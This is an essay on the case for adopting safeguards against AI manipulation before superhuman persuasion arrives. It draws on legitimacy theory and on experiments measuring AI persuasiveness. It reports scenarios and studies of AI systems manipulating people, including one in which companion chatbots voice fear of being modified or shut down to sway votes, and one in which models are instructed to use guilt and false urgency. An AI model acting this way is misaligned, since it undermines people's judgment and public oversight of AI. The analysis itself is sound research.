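# Adopting safeguards against AI manipulation before superhuman persuasion arrives

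## The case for acting early and the claims it rests on

Safeguards against AI manipulation are laws, company rules and technical measures meant to protect people's judgment from AI systems that change minds by unfair means. The case for adopting them early is that they seem to need the public's agreement, which will count for less once AI systems can produce it. However, legislators who write rules for a technology they have not yet seen may write bad ones, and bad rules can be hard to remove.

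Suppose a state asks its voters whether to ban chatbots from cultivating a user's affection in order to change the user's political views. Campaigners on both sides use AI systems to text with voters. Many voters face a long ballot, so they ask a chatbot what the measure does and how to vote on it. The company behind the chatbot will lose money if the measure passes. The measure fails by 54 to 46. Nobody can tell whether voters rejected it on its merits or because AI systems persuaded them to, and there would be the same doubt about the result if it had passed.

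Many people already use chatbots, including for help with voting. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) cites a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in 2024. Marketplace's *Using generative AI for election-related research* (2026) reported that California voters were using generative AI to sort through the 14 propositions on the November ballot. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong.

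Giving both campaigns the same tools might not help much. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the companies that build the systems can decide which positions their models will argue for, so these companies could gain influence even if every campaign had equal access. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, imagined a cruder tactic in which companies facing unwelcome regulation use the companion chatbots they sell to make people feel sorry for a companion that "is afraid of getting modified or shut down". A reader of that post then asked GPT-3, a language model of the time, for its opinion of a bill to limit persuasion by chatbots. Of five replies, two favoured the bill, two opposed it and one was muddled.

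A Californian proposal of January 2026 comes fairly close to the imagined referendum. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had proposed a ballot initiative on children and AI. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, answered with a rival initiative, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as a set of safety controls for companion chatbots. The two then merged their initiatives. According to Common Sense Media (2026), the joint text would require companies to prevent the manipulation of children through emotional dependency or simulated romance, and to submit to independent safety audits. CalMatters (2026) noted that the merger dropped an earlier ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk. Online safety groups objected that the measure would shield technology companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety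 advocates*. Still, OpenAI was promoting limits on its own product's influence over people.

### What the words mean

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. A fundraiser who wins a donation by explaining what a pound will buy for a sick child has persuaded the donor, and so has one who wins it by lying. Some writers use the word only for fair means, but Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, prefer the wider use, partly because people or AI systems instructed to change an opinion are likely to mix sound reasons with tricks. AI can also persuade without anyone intending it to. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, count it as AI persuasion whenever an AI system changes what its users believe. They give the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose conversations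 with the company's LaMDA model convinced him that it was sentient, an outcome Google had not wanted.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or impairs a person's judgment rather than giving them reasons. Barnes's example is Replika, a companion app that made users feel guilty so that they would keep talking to it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, uses a similar definition. It distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and from nudging, which changes how the options are laid out. It treats deception as a special case of manipulation. It also holds that trying to subvert a person's reasoning is itself harmful, whether or not it leads to a bad outcome. On that view, manipulating a referendum is harmful even if the law that passes is a good one.

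The line between manipulation and legitimate influence is blurred in practice. A chatbot that lists six true drawbacks of a ballot measure and leaves out its benefits gives a voter reasons but also steers them. Jones and Bergen cite this kind of selective choice of facts as a case where there may be no clear line, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Anyone drafting a safeguard (a law, company rule or technical measure meant to protect people's judgment from AI manipulation) still has to draw the line somewhere. The Californian proposal drew it at emotional dependency. Barnes sketched a browser extension that would not have to draw it case by case, because it would filter out advertisements and anything not from a certified human or an AI system certified as truthful.

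"Superhuman persuasion" has two senses. In the weak sense, it means changing minds more than expert humans do in the same setting. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI systems doing this in text conversations, against opponents who included world-champion debaters. In the strong sense, it means being able to bring most people to accept most claims, whatever the evidence. Barnes proposed a test that comes near the strong sense. A person learns beforehand that the AI may lie and can fake videos and images, then talks to a charismatic avatar for as long as they like. The system passes if, about half the time, the person ends up trusting it more than other sources and would keep choosing it over them for the next few days. Passing would not show that the system could make most people believe anything, but a system trusted that much could change its users' minds on many questions. Barnes estimated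 a 15 percent chance that such a system would be built well before AI becomes capable of long-range strategic planning, but called the number made up.

It is unclear how persuasive AI could become. The forum post *Levels of superpersuasion* ranks persuasive ability from subhuman, through the ordinary salesman and the charismatic leader, up to arbitrary control of behaviour. Its author would be surprised if AI went beyond a charismatic leader's appeal, tailored to each listener and multiplied across a population. The author argues that intelligence can't always make up for limited means of influence. A chess program far stronger than any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it has only half its pieces, and an AI that can act only through words may be similarly limited.

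### The regress and the proposed escape

A rule about what may influence people's beliefs is legitimate only if it comes from a fair procedure. The procedure is fair only if its participants can judge for themselves, which is what the rule was supposed to secure. So the procedure needs an earlier fair procedure to protect it, and that one needs another, without end. This is the legitimacy regress, a new form of an old puzzle in political philosophy about how a people can create the institutions it uses to make decisions.

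The proposed solution is to adopt the safeguards before superhuman persuaders arrive. People are still capable of unassisted deliberation, meaning they can reason in public and in private without such persuaders shaping the result. If they adopt the safeguards during this period, called the window, the first procedure in the chain needs no protection from AI manipulation, because none threatens it yet. Another reason to act within the window is that nobody yet knows for certain who will control the strongest persuaders, so each party has some reason to want rules it could accept if it ended up on the losing side.

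Part of this reasoning goes back to Barnes, who drew heavily on ideas from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term risks of AI, without claiming to represent his views. Barnes noted that developers can train a system to persuade just by asking people afterwards whether they were convinced, whereas training it to explain things correctly takes experts who can check the explanation. Progress in persuasion may therefore be faster. A system can also keep someone persuaded over repeated conversations, without changing their mind for good in one sitting, if the person trusts it above other advisers and comes back before the effect wears off. Barnes concluded that there is probably a "point of no return", when sufficiently persuasive systems are so widespread that whoever controls them can co-opt any attempt to check AI systems for truthfulness. Truth-tracking assistants and filters can protect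 people, but only if people already rely on them by then.

Barnes was writing mostly about tools that individuals adopt, and the argument for early safeguards applies the same timing to rules that bind everyone. Barnes was also tentative about the worry, rating it perhaps a tenth as large as more standard scenarios in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend, and noting that past warnings about declining public reasoning had mostly been wrong.

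Burtell and Woodside considered four responses. Prohibition is difficult because almost anything can persuade. They give the example of the Thai government, which supports Thai restaurants abroad in the hope of improving opinions of the country. A ban broad enough to cover all persuasion would include a large share of AI, while a narrower one would leave loopholes. A national ban would also do little about persuaders based abroad. Clearly identifying AI agents, through hidden signatures in their output or a duty to disclose, would help somewhat, but people can be persuaded by a machine even when they know it is one.

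Burtell and Woodside thought truthful AI looked more promising. The version that seems feasible would have a system avoid statements it could have recognised as probably false, but the system could still mislead people with true ones. People will also find it harder to check a system's statements as its abilities grow. Legal remedies, through liability and consumer regulation, could change companies' incentives, though Burtell and Woodside knew of no major liability case that had succeeded. Easy copying threatens all four responses, because a thief who steals a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can spread the model across the internet. They concluded that no response was foolproof and that society could not safely wait for a breaking point before starting. They urged haste because the work is unfinished and AI is moving fast. The regress is a different reason to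 hurry, since it would apply even to a perfect safeguard that the public had not yet accepted.

### Six claims

Set out in full, the argument for adopting safeguards early has six parts.

1. *Rules on what may influence belief need the agreement of those they bind.* Most regulation can lean on the general authority of a government. A rule about how minds may be changed also affects the opinions by which citizens would judge the rule and the government behind it, so officials who imposed one without consent would be open to the charge of managing opinion themselves. If consent is unnecessary, an expert agency could bring in safeguards at any time, and the regress never starts.

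2. *Agreement obtained under superhuman persuasion does not make a rule legitimate.* This applies to a yes as much as to a no. An AI system that talked a doubtful electorate into excellent safeguards would leave the problem where it was.

3. *Deliberation today is still free enough of it.* A good deal depends on "enough". No electorate has ever reasoned in the absence of propaganda and advertising, and the claim does not require that. It requires that people can still find out when someone has misled them, and organise in response.

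4. *That condition will end and cannot easily be restored.* There is money behind the first half. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, put worldwide spending on propaganda at perhaps ten billion dollars a year and spending on digital advertising at hundreds of billions, in a market where sellers quickly learn what works. For the second half there is Barnes's point of no return, and there are also technologies that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect for shaping preferences directly. With these a believer could make their own faith much harder to shake, and their children's too. If the influence of AI persuaders wore off after a few months without them, a public could switch them off, wait and then vote.

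5. *Rules written now can reach the later danger.* Today's drafters mostly have text chatbots in view, and the persuader that matters may turn out to be a companion with a voice and years of shared history. Burtell and Woodside give an instance of how an older rule can miss. American regulators let advertisers call something the best product ever, presumably because buyers discount such talk, but buyers may not discount it when it comes from an assistant they trust. One device for reaching further ahead is a trigger clause, a provision agreed now that takes effect only when someone observes a stated capability or event.

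6. *Mistaken early rules will cost less than waiting.* Roughly, acting early pays if the chance of a mistaken rule times the harm it does is smaller than the chance of missing the window times the harm of missing it. None of these four quantities is easy to estimate. The harm of a mistake depends a great deal on lock-in, a state in which a rule or value becomes very hard to change, for better or worse. It also depends on entrenchment, which means deliberately making a rule harder to repeal than ordinary law. Entrenchment would protect a good safeguard from later persuaders and would protect a bad one from later correction. Barnes saw the difficulty from the start, warning that even a careful effort to make AI truthful would be hard to carry out without locking in existing biases and assumptions.

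The argument needs all six claims to hold with the same meaning of "superhuman persuasion", which is harder than it looks. If the phrase means beating expert humans in a text conversation, such persuaders already exist, and advocates of early action have to show that public deliberation is still free enough of them. If it means being able to convince most people of most things, public deliberation is clearly still free enough of such persuaders, but the claim that the window for early action will close becomes a forecast about systems that may never be possible.

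## Can consent to the rules come before the rules that protect consent?

The legitimacy regress depends on the first two claims, that safeguards need the public's agreement and that agreement won by superhuman persuasion does not count. Constitutional theorists have argued for decades about a regress with the same structure, asking how a people can vote its constitution into force when it takes a constitution to settle who votes and how. Their most promising answer implies that early safeguards can escape the regress, but also that a late start would be less disastrous than advocates of early action suppose.

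### Two regresses

In *The Logic of Legitimacy*, the philosopher Zurn (2010) reconstructs two versions of the problem. The first comes from Randy Barnett, a libertarian legal theorist. Suppose a state may force people to obey its laws only because they have consented to its rule. To get their consent, the state tells them to accept its authority or leave its territory. But it has the right to put that choice to them only if it already has authority there, and that authority could come only from their consent. Zurn adds that a group drawing up the first social contract has the same problem, because it must also tell each member to consent or leave before anything gives it the right to do so.

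The second version comes from the legal theorist Frank Michelman and concerns collective votes. A founding convention can make a constitution legitimate only if the convention is fair. It must admit everyone who has a right to be there, and it needs rules for setting the agenda and counting votes. Someone has to choose those rules. If a general or a philosopher chooses them, the people did not govern themselves when it mattered most. If the people vote on them, that vote needs its own rules, and so on without end.

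In a 1996 Boston Review piece on books by Jürgen Habermas and Ronald Dworkin, Michelman discussed Americans' disagreement over whether a commitment to free speech rules out laws against racist abuse in public. Some think political equality requires such laws, and others think the laws undermine it. Suppose only a properly democratic debate can settle the matter. Whether a debate is properly democratic depends partly on what people may say in it, so citizens need the answer before they can hold the debate meant to produce it. A ban on chatbots that cultivate users' affection to serve political ends raises the same difficulty, because voters would have to debate it while such chatbots were talking to them.

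### Do the rules need consent at all?

The regress would never start if claim 1 were false, and Dworkin's view of democracy gives some reason to think it is. Dworkin, a legal philosopher, judged a constitution by what it requires, regardless of who wrote it. For him, democracy means that the government treats every member of the community with equal concern and respect. If a court secures this better than a vote would, there is no democratic objection to the court. By the same reasoning, an expert agency could legitimately ban emotional manipulation by chatbots at any time, even in a world full of superhuman persuaders, as long as the ban was a good one.

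But people disagree about which ban is a good one. Zurn, borrowing from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, replies that even if moral questions have true answers, those answers aren't self-evident, and people can bring only their beliefs about them to a political dispute. Calling a belief objectively true does not persuade anyone who holds the opposite one. An agency would have to decide where honest advice from a chatbot ends and manipulation begins, and people who would draw the line elsewhere would want to know why the agency's line binds them. The agency could hardly answer without pointing to a procedure that they have reason to accept. Its officials presumably use chatbots too. An AI that could persuade an electorate could probably persuade fifty regulators, and its owner would have more reason to target them.

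The German philosopher Habermas had another reason for wanting real public discussion. In a Boston Review essay, Michelman explains that Habermas considered a rule valid if everyone it affects could accept it in free and rational discussion. This test is hypothetical, so in principle a wise person could apply it alone, but Habermas thought nobody could do so reliably, because people learn what others need by arguing with them. When most people agree on a rule after a decent debate, their agreement is evidence that everyone could accept it. Michelman found this a rather uninspiring reason for democracy, but it explains how superhuman persuasion would undermine majority agreement. If an AI system can produce a majority for a rule whether or not people have reason to accept it, the majority is evidence only of what the system's owner wanted.

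A weaker form of Claim 1 looks right. Safeguards need a public process in which the people affected can object and get an answer, but not a referendum, let alone everyone's consent. Habermas left room for legislatures and courts. According to I-CONnect's *Habermas, the Last Towering Philosopher and Public Intellectual of Our Era*, he gave constitutional courts the job of guarding democratic communication against interest groups that try to hijack public debate, provided judges do not impose their own values.

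### The American founding

The United States is a good test of how much a flawed founding matters. In February 1787 Congress endorsed a convention to revise the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution. The delegates met in secret and wrote a new constitution instead. Under the Articles any change needed the agreement of every state, but the delegates declared that nine would be enough. James Madison admitted that this departed from the Articles, but argued that requiring unanimity would have let a single state block everything. As Zurn points out, that might be a good reason for breaking the rule, but it does not show that the founders followed it.

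*Who Authorizes the Authorizers*, a student note in the Texas Law Review, describes how Pennsylvania ratified the Constitution. Supporters presented the text to the state assembly the morning after the Constitutional Convention closed. One member, Robert Whitehill, estimated that not one Pennsylvanian in twenty had read it. Opponents stayed away so that the assembly could not legally act, until a constable dragged two of them into the chamber. Pennsylvania's ratifying convention approved the Constitution in December by 46 votes to 23. One delegate later admitted that he had carefully avoided letting local people know there were any objections.

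Enslaved people could neither consent nor leave. The Constitution counted three-fifths of them towards their states' seats in the House of Representatives, which gave slaveholders extra power, and it stopped Congress from banning the international slave trade before 1808. It also contained three provisions that could not be amended, in law or in practice, and Zurn reads all three as protecting the slave states' power.

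If the American founding was illegitimate, so were the procedures it created, including the one for amendments. The amendments that abolished slavery and promised equal protection of the laws would then be illegitimate too, because they could pass only through that procedure. (They arguably broke even that procedure, since Congress would not seat Southern representatives until their states ratified the Fourteenth Amendment.) On this reasoning, a constitution that began illegitimately can never become legitimate, however much it improves. Few other constitutions would be legitimate either. Gowder (2019), in *Reconstituting We the People*, quotes David Hume's remark that almost all governments began in usurpation or conquest, and doubts that any people has ever given itself its own fundamental law. The argument would make almost every government illegitimate, along with the abolition of slavery,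 which is a good reason to check its premises.

### A threshold or a matter of degree

Zurn thinks the faulty premise is the common assumption that legitimacy works like legal validity. A bill either becomes law on a particular date or does not become law, and anyone can check whether it went through the right steps. Even a clerk's slip can become valid law if it goes through them. If legitimacy is a threshold of this kind, every founding needs an earlier procedure that has already crossed it, and the regress has no end.

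The alternative is to treat legitimacy as what philosophers, following Kant, call a regulative ideal, a standard that people can approach but never fully reach. Zurn's example is personal autonomy. People govern themselves more or less well, and others judge how well by watching them over time and in different situations. No single decision makes a person autonomous. If legitimacy works like this, a first vote under poor rules can lend some legitimacy to better rules, which can then shape a second, fairer vote. The rules and the votes still depend on each other, but this no longer makes legitimacy impossible.

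Zurn also argues that replacing consent with another standard does not by itself escape the regress. Barnett, who raised the problem, proposed that a legal system is legitimate if it reliably protects natural rights. But every court system convicts some innocent people. If a system were legitimate only when no more than 5 percent of a year's convictions were unjust, a single DNA test clearing one more prisoner could push it past the limit and end everyone's duty to obey the state. Barnett avoids this result only because he, too, treats legitimacy as a matter of degree.

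Still, as Zurn himself points out, a despot can use the degree view to describe his regime as an approximation to democracy that sits a little lower on the scale. The view is also hard to apply, because officials need to know whether a rule binds. If a law is 60 percent legitimate, a regulator cannot respond by collecting 60 percent of a chatbot company's fine. Somebody has to draw a line in practice, even if legitimacy is a matter of degree.

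Habermas's version does better against the despot. He described a democratic constitution as a project that each generation takes over from the last and corrects. A flawed founding can be legitimate if the founders try to realise democratic ideals and set up ways for people to learn from mistakes. The despot has no record of such learning. Habermas also required later citizens to see themselves as carrying on the founders' project, but Zurn drops that requirement. Neither the British rulers of India nor the architects of apartheid South Africa intended to found a democracy, yet Zurn thinks democracies developed out of both regimes. He judges a political system by its record, its present institutions and its probable direction. By that standard post-Soviet Russia does badly, despite what its constitution promised.

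Olson (2007), in *Paradoxes of Constitutional Democracy*, objects to this reliance on the future. He argues that nobody can judge the legitimacy of a changing constitution from projections of how it will develop without a better basis for estimating the probabilities. Zurn replies that his judgments also rest on the past and present. He concedes that someone could reasonably have thought Russia was on a good path after its 1996 presidential election and been wrong. His reply works better for an old constitution than for a new safeguard. A law on manipulative chatbots passed last month would have no record, so a favourable judgment of it would rest almost entirely on a forecast.

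Gowder raises a different objection to Habermas's story, which makes today's citizens and the founders joint authors of their constitution. The United States excluded Black Americans from that authorship for most of its history, and Gowder does not think later progress simply cancels this. He draws on Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist who had escaped from slavery, and on later Black thinkers who treated the Constitution as worth keeping for what its promises could become, and who used those promises to demand inclusion. Gowder argues that if the country meets this demand, that can make the Constitution legitimate retroactively.

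*Who Authorizes the Authorizers* is stricter and denies that public acceptance, however wide, can make up for a founding that excluded people. But it allows that a badly founded constitution can become legitimate if the people can now remake it. It criticizes the American constitution for being so hard to amend that, in practice, they can't.

### An early vote on manipulation

If the state held the imagined chatbot referendum next year instead of ten years from now, the earlier date would hardly matter on the threshold view. Voters have been exposed to advertisements, party propaganda and lobbyists' talking points all their lives, and some of their beliefs about chatbots come from the companies that sell them. If that kind of influence disqualifies a vote, it would disqualify next year's vote and would have disqualified one in 1990, so voting early doesn't end the regress.

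An advocate could lower the threshold so that a vote still counts after ordinary advertising but not after superhuman persuasion. But then Zurn's problem with the wrongful convictions returns. Suppose a vote counts if AI persuaders changed the minds of fewer than 3 percent of voters. A ban would then bind everyone if they changed the minds of 2.9 percent, and nobody if they changed the minds of 3.1 percent. Legislatures can draw arbitrary lines, such as the voting age, because they already have the authority to do so, but here that authority is in dispute.

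On the degree view, next year's vote only has to be cleaner than the later one. Whether it would be depends partly on how far AI already shapes opinion, which experiments could investigate. But voters' ignorance can also spoil a vote, as it did in Pennsylvania in 1787, when hardly anyone had read the text and its supporters hid the objections. Next year's voters would be freer of AI influence than later ones, but they would probably know less about what they were voting on, since few people have yet lived with a companion chatbot for ten years. The degree view includes no rule for weighing independence against understanding, so someone who cares a lot about understanding could reasonably prefer to wait.

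People may also agree less than an early consensus suggests. As Zurn recounts, Michelman tried to stop his regress by appealing to basic principles that nearly everyone in a country shares, but then noticed a problem with this solution. People who all endorse free speech disagree about whether it protects racist abuse, so it is unclear that they endorse the same principle. Almost everyone would probably vote against "manipulation", but they would disagree about whether it includes the chatbot that lists only a measure's drawbacks, all of them true. A vote for the general principle would leave such cases to whoever applies it later, possibly after superhuman persuasion has arrived.

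The degree view also removes some of the urgency. A safeguard that a state adopts late, under heavy AI influence, would be less legitimate than it could have been, but it would still have value. Later generations could improve it, unless the influence destroyed their ability to do so. Habermas and Zurn both tie legitimacy to whether a political system can notice and correct its mistakes. A persuader in the strong sense could prevent this by convincing people that there had been no mistake.

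Protecting a process of learning seems a better reason for acting early than the purity of the first vote. Zurn thinks origins matter because they start such a process, which cannot begin from just anywhere. A safeguard in place before superhuman persuasion arrives could keep the process going, even if the vote that adopted the safeguard was hasty and lopsided. The safeguard might do so even if a court or an agency had imposed it, provided that citizens could change it afterwards. Zurn similarly says that a constitution imposed by a foreign power can become legitimate if it really lets the people govern themselves, although this does not give anyone permission to impose one.

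### Approval from people the rule has shaped

Some of the people most affected by a safeguard can agree to it only after it is adopted. California's proposal on companion chatbots concerned children, who cannot vote, and any lasting rule will bind people not yet born. Suppose the state adopts its ban next year, and thirty years later 80 percent of citizens support it. Many of them will have grown up under the ban. It will have influenced which arguments they heard and in what form, and so helped create their support for it.

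That alone cannot disqualify the approval, since every lasting institution shapes the people who judge it. State leaders appointed most of the delegates who drafted West Germany's constitution in 1948, and the Allied occupiers could have vetoed the result. Gowder cites the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller's account of how the constitution nevertheless became the country's most respected public institution. Many of the Germans who came to respect it had grown up under it. For Gowder, endorsement counts if people come to it through things like learning and the experience of solving problems together under the constitution, but not if it results simply from propaganda or state terror.

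His condition is hard to apply to a rule that decides what counts as propaganda. Suppose one safeguard requires any chatbot that discusses politics to disclose who pays for it and to give the best opposing case when a user asks. A second safeguard lets a public body certify chatbots as truthful and bans all the others. If 80 percent of citizens approve of the first rule, their approval is meaningful because they could easily have heard the case against it. Under the second rule, citizens who wonder whether certification works will ask a certified chatbot, so the same 80 percent approval might show either that the rule works well or that the certifier has protected itself from criticism.

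Gowder points out that he did not write the code of the word processor he used for his article, but he is still the article's author because the program lets him write almost anything. Someone who could write only in Newspeak, the official language in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be much less of an author because Newspeak limits what its speakers can express. Disclosure resembles the word processor. Certification could resemble either one, depending on whether the certifier lets its own critics through.

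Later approval can justify an early rule if the people approving it had a real chance to discover that it was a mistake. Evidence from places without the rule can help them do so. Zurn wants citizens to learn from the problems and solutions of other democracies, and a neighbouring country that never adopted the ban would show whether its people were any worse off. If people still approve of the rule after seeing such a comparison, their approval deserves more weight than that of people who never heard of one. But leaving the rule open to criticism also carries a risk, because a persuaded majority could repeal it.

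### The accurate persuader

Claim 2 is easy to accept when the persuader lies, but harder when everything it says is accurate. For example, Dana is undecided about the ban and talks for an hour to a superhuman persuader that gives her only accurate facts. If she comes away correctly believing that the ban would protect people from manipulation, and votes for it, does her consent count?

There is a good case for counting Dana's vote. The persuader gave her reasons, so it is not obvious that it manipulated her. People get many of their true beliefs from someone who knows more and argues better than they do, and discarding her vote because the persuader argued too well would be a little insulting to her. A follower of Dworkin could add that the ban is a good law, and that this matters more than how the persuader won her vote.

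But it also matters why she heard those facts. The system could have told her thousands of true things about the ban. Suppose it picked the eight that would win Dana's support, and under the opposite instruction would have picked eight others, equally true, that turned her against the ban. Then her vote shows which instruction the system had, but not whether she has good reason to accept the ban, which on Habermas's account was the point of asking her. Dana is right by luck, and Zurn holds that nobody attains an ideal such as autonomy through a lucky guess, because it has to come from a person's own abilities. He is writing about whole lives and political systems, so applying his point to a single vote stretches it, though probably not too far.

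Suppose instead that the actual conversation is the same, but if the system had argued against the ban, Dana would have asked what it was leaving out, and the answers would have brought her back to supporting the ban. Her consent then counts for a great deal, because the merits of the ban affected her decision. Consent is worthless when the persuader could have obtained the opposite answer just as easily, even if every statement was true. The persuader's skill alone does not make it worthless.

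Barristers can also argue either side of a case, and courts do not throw out verdicts for that reason. But unlike a superhuman persuader, a barrister often loses, and a jury normally hears one on each side. Two superhuman persuaders arguing against each other might restore something like a trial if the truth is easier to argue for, but the verdict would be a poor guide to the truth if the side with more computing power usually won.

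Claim 2 is true almost by definition for superhuman persuasion in the strong sense, since a persuader that strong can get either answer from voters. In the weak sense, the claim is false as stated. If an AI system wins over somewhat more voters than an expert campaigner would, the merits can still decide most votes, so the result is still evidence of what people have reason to accept, though worse evidence. Researchers could measure how much a particular system weakens that evidence by having it argue for a ban with one group of voters and against the same ban with a similar group. If the two groups moved equally far in opposite directions, the votes the system won would be very weak evidence about the ban.

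## Has superhuman persuasion already arrived?

Experiments can test part of Claim 3, that people today still deliberate freely enough to give meaningful consent. AI systems already beat expert humans at changing minds by text, which is superhuman persuasion in the weak sense, but no tested system comes near the strong sense. A vote on safeguards probably depends less on whether AI meets either definition than on how many voters these systems reach and who directs them.

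### Contests with expert humans

The best evidence on the weak sense comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered their plans for all four before collecting data. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human without being told which, and rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers measured the effect by comparing the final ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

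Random online workers provided a baseline. Another group came through a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which proposals to use, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. AI beat every group:

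| Human persuaders | Number | Humans' effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more checkable claims, but their one-point gain could easily have been due to chance. The highest estimate for any individual, a coached debater, was four points below the AI average.

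The fourth experiment measured donations because changing a rating costs nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that a related experiment, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), had shown that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. AI and 18 canvassers tried to persuade participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. However, £1 is a small stake, and votes might be harder to change.

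### The lead disappears at human speed

The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. AI's lead over the coached debaters then fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

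Hackenburg and colleagues think the number of factual claims explains most of this. The unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted ones about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. Participants also found the restricted AI's arguments weaker and felt they had learned less from it, while their ratings of its warmth fell only about half as much. But the restriction changed length, speed and number of claims at once, so although the experiment shows that restricting the AI removes its lead, the evidence that claims are the reason is only correlational.

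The machine seems to argue no better than a coached champion and simply types faster, but voters will usually meet the fast version. Even the slow version is remarkable, because a campaign can run a thousand copies of a chatbot but can't hire a thousand world-class debaters. The result also suggests capping the length and speed of political chatbots' messages as a safeguard. A cap would not require anyone to define manipulation, although it would slow down honest answers too.

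AI's lead may be smaller in speech, since people can take in spoken words only as fast as someone says them. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), 24 people talked with an AI by voice, in clips of at most 30 seconds, and these conversations changed their minds more than a control conversation did. This result doesn't show whether the AI would be more persuasive than a skilled human speaker.

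The main experiments have other limits, which could bias the results in either direction. The persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or family doctor might do much better. The platform blocked copying and pasting, which kept humans from using AI text but also from pasting in prepared arguments. Participants had volunteered for paid surveys and spent longer discussing policy than most people would choose to. These limits don't change the result for text conversations between strangers, where superhuman persuasion in the weak sense has arrived.

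### Where the ability comes from

An earlier and larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes AI persuasive by having 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but given different later training, differed by 3.5 points.

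Tailoring messages to each voter's personality and background, the focus of much public worry, added less than half a point on average. Simple instructions mattered more. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible, and worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to the listener's morals.

The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would be most persuasive, and had the chatbot send that one. With this method, a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A safeguard that applied only to the largest AI companies would therefore miss some persuasive models.

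The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what made the models more persuasive, because telling a model to make things up did not increase its persuasiveness. Perhaps accuracy fell because a model that tries to make 25 factual claims in one conversation runs out of accurate ones.

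*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with existing campaign advertisements in two American experiments with a total of 19,145 participants. Chatbots raised support for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, and a campaign-style video raised it by 13.5. Chatbots arguing against a higher minimum wage shifted opinion by 13.6 points. The comparison video on that issue appeared as a blank page, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting a figure from an earlier study.

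This comparison favors the chatbots because the video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chat had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. A campaign that could show a voter ten advertisements in the same time might do just as well. Still, the earlier study, which used an older model in a similar setting, found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion.

The two projects had different results on whether facts make AI more persuasive. Chen and colleagues gave their models the same instruction to use many facts and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 points to 11. Urging people to act, such as by signing a petition, was associated with larger changes of opinion, while citing sources and numbers made no clear difference. These are correlations too, and a chatbot may urge action mostly when someone already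 seems to agree. For now, it seems safer to say that AI's persuasiveness benefits from producing a lot of relevant text quickly than to say that it depends on facts.

### Persuasion and manipulation

These results do not distinguish fair persuasion from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues tried to do so in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. They counted the manipulative tactics in the model's messages and separately measured changes in what people believed and did. They called the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because someone might change their mind for good reasons even if the model's messages used manipulative tactics.

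The model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, promoted one side of a question about public policy, investments or food supplements. Some participants talked to a version instructed to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. Others talked to a version that had the same hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive them. A third group read cards slanted towards one side.

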